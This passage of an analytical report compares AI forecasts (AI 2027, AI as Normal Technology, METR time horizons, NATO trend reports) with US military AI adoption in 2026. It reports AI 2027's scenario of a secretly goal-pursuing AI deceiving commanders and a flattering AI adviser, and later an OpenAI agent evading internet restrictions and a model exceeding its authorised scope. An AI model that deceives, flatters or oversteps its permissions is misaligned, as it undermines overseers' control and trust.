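Extending the survey trend assumes that firms will keep adopting AI at roughly today's pace. Two works from April 2025 differ on whether far more capable AI would change that pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which cabinet members and military leaders consult an AI adviser by December 2027. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform most fields.

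### From longer tasks to AI advisers in government

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a rougher scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and US export controls on AI chips, though the team says it also got many things wrong. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*. Its forecasts through the end of 2026 mostly extend trends in computing power and test scores. *AI 2027* assumes that AI speeds up AI research from 2027 onward, and the team says its uncertainty increases substantially from that point.

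AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its argument starts from the length of the programming tasks that AI can finish, which has been growing exponentially. If the growth rate also rises, then by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled person years. AI 2027 assumes that this is enough for a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but faster and more cheaply.

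AI 2027 next assumes that automated coding speeds up AI research. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its AI in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, partly because experiments still need scarce computing power. As the AI gets better at choosing experiments, this multiple rises to 10 in June and 50 in September.

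AI 2027 attributes about half of overall AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast as normal, which AI 2027 gives as about five. In the scenario, AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December 2027. AI 2027 says these advances could plausibly happen five times slower or faster. At the slow end, the scenario's events of 2027 would last until the end of 2031.

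The last premise is that companies and governments start using these systems soon after they exist.

| Date in the scenario | Companies | Government and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents are unreliable, but many companies find uses for them | |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs and creates others | The defence department hires OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research, but integration is slow |
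| June 2027 | OpenBrain starts taking its AI's advice on strategy | |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap AI remote worker to the public | |
| August 2027 | | Older models are on trial in data analysis and surveillance, but the latest are not yet in military command and control |
| December 2027 | Businesses choose from a growing range of AI products | Cabinet members and military leaders consult the most capable AI |
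| 2028 | The most capable AI reaches the public and transforms the economy | The armed forces speed up deployment and take humans out of the loop |

The last two rows come from the darker of the scenario's two endings, in which the company keeps racing a Chinese rival. No row gives a share of firms, military units or decisions, so the scenario gives dates for first use and general availability but not for wide use.

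AI 2027 gives a plausible account of how an AI adviser gains trust. OpenBrain's staff are sceptical at first but become less so as the AI builds up a good record on short-term decisions. The AI also tends to tell people what they want to hear, which makes it less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to judge. If this is right, a company would trust AI to set stock levels years before it trusted AI to decide on a merger. By mid-2028 in the scenario, the authorities accept the AI's recommendations so often that it makes most of the decisions, though it is still formally an adviser.

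The military dates in AI 2027 depend on a more unusual chain of events. In the scenario, an AI that is secretly pursuing its own goals convinces commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and they respond by taking humans out of the loop. A reader who doubts any of these events has little reason to accept 2028 as a forecast of when armed forces would take that step through ordinary procurement.

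### The authors' own dates and grades

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the co-authors, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but their medians were somewhat later by the time they published it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that the scenario depicts something like their mode, the single most likely year. The mode and median can differ by several years. For example, if a forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 48% spread over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030.

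Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 when AI 2027 was published. In July 2025 the team updated its model, which moved the median about a year and a half later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. People who cite the scenario as predicting AGI in 2027 are therefore giving a date its authors thought was less likely than not.

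AI 2027 makes numerical forecasts that can be checked. For example, it forecast that agents in mid-2025 would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The authors first judged that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The scenario places the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75% in about November 2027. The milestones of December 2027 would move to about May 2029 at 65%, or November 2028 at 75%.

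Being only a year or two late would be a good result for such a bold forecast. But the grades cover a period for which AI 2027 mostly extended trends. They can't yet test its most important premise, that automated research will make progress many times faster.

### What a time horizon measures

The trend in task length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

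The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that, according to the figures *AI 2027* cites. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The May 2026 version of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

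METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs enough tasks of about that length, including many that the model fails. If a model solves nearly all of the shorter tasks and there are only a few long ones, two or three lucky successes can move its horizon by many hours. Doubling times that depend on the newest models are uncertain for the same reason.

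The scenario requires much faster growth than either trend. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or about seven doublings from 16 hours. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in summer 2028 if it doubled every four months, or in spring 2030 if it doubled every seven months. To get there by March 2027, it would have to double about every seven weeks. The gap is smaller if the true horizon in spring 2026 was well above 16 hours, but the scenario also requires 80% reliability on tasks that take years.

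### Succeeding half the time

An agent with a 16-hour time horizon would fail half of all 16-hour tasks, so that horizon alone would not make it safe for a company to leave the agent unsupervised for two days. The horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. In a simple version of the fitted curve, the success rate is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes.

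An AI adviser that is right only half the time can still be useful, because a person checks its work. Suppose a task takes an analyst four hours, and checking the AI's answer takes her half an hour. If she redoes the work whenever the answer is wrong, she spends 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours on average, which saves her more than a third of her time.

The saving depends on her noticing the errors, which people don't always do. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on tasks within its abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current models are much better, so the effect sizes are probably out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust managers'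 own reports of how much AI helps them.

An average success rate also doesn't show how predictable the failures are. If an agent handles 90% of invoices correctly and always fails on the ones in foreign currencies, a company can send those to its staff. If it fails on a random 10%, somebody has to check every invoice. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

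This objection pushes the dates back but doesn't rule out wide use of agents. On the curve above, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is 1/99 of its 50% horizon. If horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape, models would reach 99% success on 16-hour tasks a little over two years after they reach 50%. Reaching that reliability outside tests could take longer, because real work is usually messier than a test with a clear right answer.

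### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that AI forecasts often merge. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion comes last, as people adopt a product and then adapt to it. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives the example of AI code editors, which some people have started using to make simple apps. He also points to a big gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

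Each stage can delay the next. A developer might release a better language model every few months, but a bank still needs time to build a lending product on it and to show regulators that the product treats applicants fairly. Its loan officers then have to learn when to overrule the product. A better model could make the product faster to build without shortening the other two steps.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts the longest delays where errors are dangerous. Prospect reports that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, studied hospitals' attempts to use AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that these systems often failed in real use. They also cite self-driving cars, which took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Much military work is at least as dangerous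 as medicine or driving, so their argument suggests that AI agents will be widely used in offices before they are widely used in weapons.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity in factories as its main historical example. The RAND review of AGI forecasting cites research showing that productivity across US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Many factories had replaced a steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same system of shafts and belts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work.

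The history of factory electrification is good evidence that a technology's benefits can take decades to appear, but weaker evidence about how long it takes to be used. A factory that had replaced its steam engine with an electric motor was already using electricity, even if its output had hardly changed. Factories also had to install motors at considerable cost, whereas a company can start using a new AI model over the internet on the day it is released. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

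Self-driving cars were late mainly because, for years, nobody had a car that could drive safely without help in ordinary traffic. That was a delay in feasibility, so it is weak evidence of how long companies wait to deploy a system that works. That wait can be short, as it was for XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation, though XCON did one narrow job in one company.

Narayanan's slides also report that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures can't show how long the share of work hours will stay that low.

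### Where the two sides disagree

In AI 2027, progress speeds up mainly because OpenBrain uses its AI to improve its AI, which requires hardly any adoption outside the company. OpenBrain has strong reasons to adopt its own AI quickly, and banks and armies could take 20 years to adopt today's systems without slowing this process. Evidence of slow adoption elsewhere therefore casts doubt mainly on the scenario's dates for AI use in business and defence, and much less on its dates for AI capabilities.

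*AI 2027* also assumes that very capable systems would speed up their own deployment. An AI that could do any office job could presumably rewrite a company's old software, train its staff and prepare evidence for regulators. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. However, AI can't remove a law that requires a human decision or shorten a hospital trial that must follow patients for a year.

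*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks, reliability and slow diffusion but rejects the word "normal". A commenter there pointed out that Scott Alexander had already made a similar case. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, yet his own median forecast is that AI will take ten years after AGI to do half of knowledge work. He evidently expects very capable AI soon but thinks offices will take years to hand their work over to it.

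Some of the dispute is about the label "normal technology", which Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, predicts people will misinterpret. The essay counts electricity as normal, even though it changed nearly every industry. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that readers who were won over by GPT-5's disappointing release may have misunderstood the thesis. Their argument is about what happens after a model exists, so a single weak or strong model can't confirm or refute it. Figures on AI use inside organisations would be a better test.

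Authors from both sides later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems exist, and that those systems would not be normal if companies built and deployed them in the near future. They also agreed that AI should not be making important decisions or controlling critical systems. Their remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether and when companies will build the more general systems.

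The RAND review similarly separates how fast AI improves from how fast it spreads, and notes that someone can expect fast progress and slow diffusion. It blurs this distinction in one place, where it says the AI Impacts survey's date for automating all occupations requires deployment, although the survey question was about feasibility. According to the review, language models wrote most of its first draft, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.

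The review rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, but gives its lowest rating to specific dates for AGI and forecasts of economic impact. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate the forecasts are. Nobody can measure accuracy yet, because no forecast of AGI has come true and most of the dates have not passed. The review also warns that forecasts can affect what they predict. For example, a company that expects a rival to have AGI in 2028 may spend more to get there first, and a government that expects the same may tighten its rules.

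### Combining feasibility with the deployment lag

A forecast of wide use needs one probability distribution for when a capability arrives and another for the lag until it is widely used. In an invented example, "wide use" means that half of large companies let an AI agent make most of their routine purchases. A forecaster thinks the first agent reliable enough for this has a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2029 and 30% in 2032. She expects the lag from then until wide use to be two years (30%), five years (40%) or ten years (30%). If the arrival date and the lag are independent, there are nine possible outcomes.

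| Agent feasible in | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (30%) | 2029: 9% | 2032: 12% | 2037: 9% |
| 2029 (40%) | 2031: 12% | 2034: 16% | 2039: 12% |
| 2032 (30%) | 2034: 9% | 2037: 12% | 2042: 9% |

Three of these outcomes bring wide use by 2032, with a combined probability of 9% + 12% + 12% = 33%. The forecaster is certain that the agent will be feasible by 2032, but thinks it probably won't be widely used by then. The median year for wide use is 2034.

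If AI helps companies deploy it and every lag is half as long, the chance rises to 58%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about feasibility haven't changed. Wide use then comes in time with any of the three lags if the agent arrives in 2027 (30%), and with either of the two shorter lags if it arrives in 2029 (0.4 × 0.7 = 28%).

The result also depends on the assumption that the lag is independent of when the agent arrives. Companies may be unprepared for an agent that arrives in 2027, but by 2032 they would have spent five more years writing rules and fixing their data. In the extreme case, the earliest agent always has the ten-year lag, the middle one the five-year lag and the latest one the two-year lag. Wide use then comes in 2034 or 2037, and its chance by 2032 falls from 33% to zero, even though the separate forecasts for the agent's arrival and the lag are unchanged.

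### Revenue and pauses in 2026

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence from 2026 for the faster view. *AI 2027* predicted that OpenBrain would have $35 billion of revenue that year. Axios reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures scale a recent period's sales to a full year, so they overstate what a fast-growing company will earn in the calendar year. Even so, if the reports are right, OpenAI will probably pass $35 billion in 2026.

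Customers' spending on AI is evidently growing faster than it would if they were only experimenting. But revenue doesn't show what they use AI for, and much of it could come from a few heavy spenders.

The pauses in AI development in 2026 suggest the opposite. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and their use with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model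 did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

A pause in training delays feasibility. Withholding a trained model adds to the deployment lag, because companies can't use the model until it is released. If every feasibility date in the example above moved one year later, the chance of wide use by 2032 would fall from 33% to 21%. A two-week pause would barely change that chance, so the effect depends on whether the pauses become longer or more frequent.

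*AI 2027* anticipated that the leading company would withhold its best models from the public, but in its scenario the company, OpenBrain, keeps using them for its own research. When evidence emerges that one of the models may be working against the company, a committee votes 6–4 to continue using it. OpenAI's September pause also covered some internal use, so it could slow research. If the pause lasts, it will be evidence against the assumption that competition will keep a leading company from stopping.

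OpenAI's reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reliability. The model may well have been more capable than the ones already on sale, but OpenAI could not rely on it to stay within its permissions. A company deciding whether to let an agent place its orders would have the same reason to wait.

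## Expert assessments of AI in military decisions up to 2045

Armed forces have at least as much reason as companies to hold back an AI agent that may exceed its permissions. In 2020, NATO's scientists expected AI software for "advanced decision making" to be fully mature by 2025, but in 2023 they gave a date of 2030–2035 for a similar category.

The estimates come from NATO's Science & Technology Organization, which draws on a network of about 5,000 scientists, engineers and analysts. It advises NATO's leaders and member countries through reports that cover the next 20 years, but these reports do not state NATO's official position.

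### How NATO dates a technology

In *Science & Technology Trends 2020-2040*, Reding and Eaton (2020) divided each technology, such as AI or autonomy, into several parts. They gave each part a technology readiness level and a "horizon", the year by which they expected it to be fully mature. They based the levels mainly on NATO's monitoring of research, other forecasts and standard calculators. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions.

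Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues (2023) also surveyed NATO's scientific network for the next edition, *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043*. They equated full maturity with level 9, at which a system has worked in real missions, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted level 8 when they scored the forecasts of the 1990s. But a single system could still meet the stricter test, so NATO's horizon is closer to a date of first successful use than to one of wide use.

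The 2020 edition also rated how much attention each technology was getting, using five stages based on Gartner's "hype cycle", the last of which is mainstream use. Reding and Eaton put advanced decision making in the third stage, disillusionment, even though they expected it to be fully mature within five years. They gave no date for the last stage. The 2023 edition dropped the stages on the grounds that they added little to the readiness levels, so it no longer included the rating most closely related to wide use.

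The categories are so broad that it is hard to judge whether a forecast date was right. DART, the logistics planner from the time of the 1991 Gulf War, could count as decision software that reached level 9 more than 30 years before 2025. Someone who expects such software to compare a commander's options in battle would not count it. Reding and Eaton warn that the parts of a technology may develop very differently from the whole.

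### How the dates moved

The two editions use different names for some categories, so the pairs below are only approximate matches.

| Category in 2020 (name in 2023, if different) | Level, 2020 | Level, 2023 | Full maturity, 2020 edition | Full maturity, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced decision making (novel applications and decision making) | 6 | 5–6 | 2025 | 2030–2035 |
| Applied AI (applications) | 6 | 5–6 | 2030 | 2025–2030 |
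| Advanced algorithms (advanced AI) | 4 | 3–4 | 2030 | 2035 or later |
| Human-machine symbiosis | 4 | 3–4 | 2035 | 2035 or later |
| Autonomous systems (enhanced robotics and autonomous systems) | 6 | 5–6 | 2025 | 2025–2030 |
| Human-machine teaming | 4 | 3–4 | 2030 | 2030–2035 |
| Countermeasures to autonomous systems | 5 | 3–4 | 2025 | 2030–2035 |

Every technology looks slightly less ready in 2023, mostly because the survey grouped the readiness levels in pairs, so a technology still at level 6 would appear as 5–6. Only the countermeasures clearly fell. The survey also grouped the years, and four of the seven dates are consistent with no change. The other three, including the one for decision making, moved later by at least five years.

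In the later edition, NATO expected decision software to arrive later and lowered its expected effect from "revolutionary" to "high". NATO uses nearly the same grades as O'Hanlon, except that it also counts more than doubling some measure of performance as revolutionary.

This doesn't show that progress had slowed. The 2023 ratings came largely from a survey, and different people may have had different opinions. The new category also covers "novel" applications, and it may never look mature because people stop calling an application novel once it has been in service for a while. The timing may also matter, because many of the scientists had probably not yet used a capable chatbot when they answered. The report came out four months after ChatGPT, and some of its source material dates from October 2022.

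A few years earlier, NATO's view of AI as a whole had moved much further, and in the opposite direction. In a previous trend report, NATO Science & Technology Organization (2018) listed AI among the technologies that would cause disruption in more than 20 years, or the late 2030s at the earliest. Two years later, Reding and Eaton wrote that AI was already disrupting military capabilities or would have a significant effect within five to ten years. Such a large change in two years suggests that the dates depend heavily on who is judging and what they mean by disruption.

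The 2023 edition again predicted disruption in the next five to ten years, in a passage quoted in The Alphen Group's *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (2023). This moved the predicted period from 2025–2030 to 2028–2033. If every edition repeats the phrase, the predicted date will keep moving later, as it has for human-level AI, which forecasters have often placed about 20 years ahead.

NATO released the current edition of its Science & Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* on 9 April 2025. The report is organised around six trends, one of which is a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology. According to Wilton Park's *Science and technology trends*, a report on a workshop held the same month, NATO has dropped data from its list of emerging technologies because the field is now mature.

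NATO now considers data mature, but this does not necessarily include decision software. Both earlier editions listed decision making under data, yet the 2023 edition expected data storage to be fully mature by 2025 and decision-making applications no earlier than 2030.

### What kind of adviser NATO expects

Reding and Eaton thought that AI was unlikely to reach human-level general ability by 2040. That roughly matches AI Impacts' surveys, in which the forecast was a 50% chance of machines surpassing people at every task by 2047 in the 2023 round and by 2042 in the December 2024 round. Useful AI advisers could arrive well before any of these dates.

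In the 2023 edition, Reding and colleagues expect mostly modest AI advisers, such as military versions of voice assistants like Siri and Alexa, and software that recommends courses of action or supports war games. They think logistics is ready for early adoption because managing military spare parts and repairs is similar to what companies already do.

They also describe a "virtual command advisor" that would reason like a person and draw on previous operations to advise commanders in real time. DARPA wanted something similar from its battle-management system in 1983. The adviser appears on a "conjecture card", a short sketch meant to start a discussion, and has no date or probability. Other cards in the same volume describe space elevators and wars over asteroid mining, and it would be wrong to cite any of the cards as a NATO forecast.

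NATO has also used games to judge which technologies would matter. In February 2021, more than 200 soldiers, officials, researchers and people from industry joined an online exercise to assess how technologies would affect military operations. They worked in groups of eight to fourteen, each with one of four scenarios. Such a game can show that commanders would value a reliable AI adviser, but it can't show how long one would take to build.

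### Why adoption could be slow

One obstacle is a lack of data. Reding and colleagues note that developers of military AI often lack suitable training data, while civilian developers can use large public collections. Armies collect repair records every day in peacetime, but they have few records of how a brigade commander's decisions turned out against a capable enemy, and those may come from a war fought with different weapons.

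Scarce data also make testing slow. To be 95% confident that its planning software makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of operations, an army would need about 300 realistic trials with no serious errors, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. If its headquarters hold a total of 30 large exercises a year, that would take ten years. Simulations could provide 300 trials in a day, but they would test the software only in a simulated war, and the designers of the simulation face the same shortage of data.

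Software that keeps learning creates a further problem, because after each update the army may be using a system that differs from the one it tested. Reding and colleagues say the benefits of continuous learning have to be balanced against the need to approve a system for a mission. An army could freeze the software after testing, but then the software could not adapt when the enemy changed tactics, which was the weakness of the radar that DARPA described in 1983.

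Accountability is harder in an alliance than in a single army because advice to a NATO commander has to fit each country's rules on when its forces may attack. If software recommends a strike that one member's rules allow and another's forbid, the commander needs to know which facts the recommendation depends on, and many AI systems can't explain that. *A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* adds that public distrust and civilian laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation can hinder the use of AI systems across borders. It criticises the latest edition of NATO's trends report for treating technology as an outside force that shapes politics, when politics and institutions also shape technology.

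Planning and procurement add more years. NATO periodically agrees with its members on which military capabilities each will provide. According to an appendix to the Wilton Park report, NATO will next divide up the requirements in 2029, and most of the resulting targets fall within six years, or by 2035. If the cycle then repeats every four years, decision software that planners accept in 2030 would wait until 2033 for a target, and members might not meet it until 2039. However, countries can buy software without waiting for NATO, and an update to an existing system may not need a new target.

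The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that military innovations spread more slowly the more they cost per unit and the more they require armed forces to reorganise. AI advisers cost little per unit, since a program is cheap to copy, but they may require a lot of reorganisation. If software can compare ten plans in a minute, a headquarters has to decide which officers still write plans, who checks the software's work and who answers for a bad recommendation. Reding and Eaton quote the British general Richard Barrons, who expected civilian technology to transform war over "at least a generation".

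### Why adoption could be fast

The main military argument for AI is speed, because a force can act before its enemy is ready if it understands the situation and decides sooner. Reding and Eaton expected competing networks of AI systems to make decisions so quickly that people would need new ways of working with them.

The value of faster decisions depends on how much of the total response time is spent deciding. If a staff takes 12 hours to plan a river crossing and the brigade then takes 24 hours to move, software that plans in one hour cuts the total from 36 hours to 25, or by about 31%. Even instant planning would save only a third of the time. In missile defence or a cyberattack, deciding may take up most of the response time, so speed is a much stronger reason to use AI there than in planning a land campaign.

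Fear of rivals could also push armed forces to adopt AI sooner than they otherwise would. Reding and colleagues point to China's concept of "intelligentized warfare" and warn that opponents with fewer legal and ethical limits may use AI at every stage of an attack. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has warned that countries that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing. If so, AI would be deployed sooner, because testing is the slowest step, but accidents could later delay further deployment.

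Rivalry probably affects what armies buy more than what their officers use. A defence ministry can buy a planning system within a year because a rival has one, but the purchase doesn't make officers trust the system's advice. If so, forecasts based on contracts or announcements would date actual use too early.

Armed forces also benefit from commercial investment, because companies pay for most AI development. An army can adapt an existing model instead of funding the research itself, as DARPA had to do in the 1980s. This makes capable models available sooner but does much less to provide combat data or settle who is accountable. NATO expects early use of AI in logistics, which is consistent with this because logistics is the military work most like commercial work.

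Reding and colleagues thought the weaknesses of existing methods might lead within five to ten years to another "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding collapse. AI companies' revenue in 2026 suggests that no such winter has begun, though the forecast period runs until 2033.

### No probability of wide use

NATO doesn't attach probabilities to its dates. Metaculus and similar forecasting sites also don't appear to offer a numerical probability that armed forces will widely use AI advisers or agents in command decisions.

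Such a question would be difficult to write. One example could be "Will at least half of the US Army's brigade headquarters use AI to compare courses of action in most of their large exercises in 2035?" Even with a question this specific, someone would have to count the headquarters that used AI this way, and the army might keep the figures secret. A question about contracts would be easier to settle from public records, but it would measure purchases rather than use.

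## US defence department deadlines for AI in command, and use so far

The US defence department does not attach probabilities to its plans for AI, but officials have set several deadlines and regularly announce how many people use the software. In one week of September 2026, more than 2 million of the department's roughly 3 million staff used its general AI portal, apparently mostly for office work. Maven, which helps commanders find and strike targets, had about 80,000 users by one estimate, and a person still orders the strikes.

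### Three official deadlines

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), an independent body that advised Congress, was led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former deputy defence secretary Robert Work. In NSCAI's 2021 *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, they wrote that the US defence department "must be AI-ready" by 2025. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* defines this as having staff with basic digital skills, and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The department could have met that standard before many commanders used AI. FedScoop's *AI commission tells DOD to get AI infrastructure ready by 2025* also describes the draft of this recommendation as a deadline for infrastructure.

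The department came close to the target only for office software. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives all its staff commercial AI models for unclassified work only. By June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up for AI training, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That is less than 2% of staff, though others may have learned to use AI elsewhere.

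The commission had also wanted the department to define a common network for the armed forces by the end of 2021. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still had no framework to guide its work on linking the forces' command systems, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The department therefore missed the 2025 target, unless access to a chatbot for unclassified work counts as meeting it.

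On 30 April 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Army Transformation and Acquisition Reform*, Hegseth ordered the army to "enable AI-driven command and control" at theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. Elsewhere in the order he wrote "by the end of 2026", so "by 2027" could mean before that year begins or before it ends. He also did not say what would count as "AI-driven".

The army could meet the order by installing suitable software in every headquarters. A stricter test would be whether staff use it in most large exercises, or whether commanders usually start from a plan the software proposed. At least one corps had made progress before Hegseth's order. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000 people. But these were exercises, and targeting is only one part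 of command.

The army will probably pass the installation test on time. The stricter tests look much harder to pass, since NATO's scientists wrote in 2023 that similar decision software would not be fully mature before 2030. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that the US Air Force was still experimenting in July 2026 with tools that suggest courses of action.

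### The January 2026 strategy

The newest deadlines come from an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. President Trump gave the defence department this name by executive order, though only Congress can change its official name. Hegseth set up seven projects in the strategy and told users to give a first demonstration of each by 9 July. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack.

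The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the launch of Agent Network in June. The network's agents are supposed to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. They do not select or strike targets by themselves, so the system would be an AI adviser even though it consists of agents.

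The launch came before the July deadline, but the department did not say whether officers at the three regional commands it named as partners had tried the software. In September the CDAO, the department's AI office, still described the project as development and experimentation. That is weak evidence of a delay, because the office was repeating the wording of the January strategy and may not have updated its website.

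In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that some tasks need more computation than the language models behind such agents can perform. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, or piece of a word, however hard the question is. For example, an aircraft could visit 20 targets in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, far too many for a model to compare one at a time in its answer.

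This is a good reason to doubt that a model working by itself has found the best route. It is a weaker objection to agents, because an agent can use an ordinary route-planning program. A staff officer couldn't compare all the routes by hand either, and a commander usually needs a good route more than the best possible one.

Hegseth also wanted the department to receive new AI models within 30 days of their public release. The department announced a partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, but ChatGPT did not reach GenAI.mil until 31 August, after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Adding a new supplier takes more work than updating an existing supplier's model, so this delay doesn't show that every update will be late. But the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that getting from a call for proposals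 to permission to run software on the department's networks could take 18 months. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that his office is testing AI tools to speed up these approvals.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

Officials have published many figures for GenAI.mil, but they count different things.

| 2026 | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
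| February | 1.1 million | Different people who had used it since December |
| May | 1.3 million, with over 57 million prompts | Users and requests since December |
| Early June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day", according to an official |
| June | Over 1.6 million | People who had ever used it |
| July | About 1.7 million, with over 100,000 custom agents | Users since December |
| September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

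The February figure comes from DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, the May figure from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), and the July total from Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made the claim about daily use in a talk, but it is almost certainly wrong. If 1.5 million people each sent the portal just one prompt a day, they would send 57 million in 38 days. Staff took about five and a half months to send that many, an average of roughly 350,000 a day.

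Even if each user sent only one prompt a day, only about 12% of staff used the portal on an average day up to May. At five prompts each, about 2% did. Use was probably higher by May than in the first weeks, but Michael seems to have given the number of people who had ever used the portal as the number of daily users. For comparison, Metaculus reports that about 15% of all US workers used AI daily in May.

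The September figure of more than 2 million users is better evidence of active use because it covers a single week. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, attributes it to the department's top AI officer. It is about two thirds of staff, whereas adoption among US firms would not reach half until 2029 if recent trends continue. However, one employer can give all its staff access at once, while millions of firms each have to decide for themselves.

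The increase is also surprisingly fast. On 1 September Fortune (2026) still gave the total number of users as 1.7 million. Weekly users can't outnumber total users, so either at least 300,000 people first used the portal within about three weeks or the total was out of date. The arrival of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August may have attracted new users, and some existing users may have opened the portal out of curiosity and not come back.

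### What staff do with the portal

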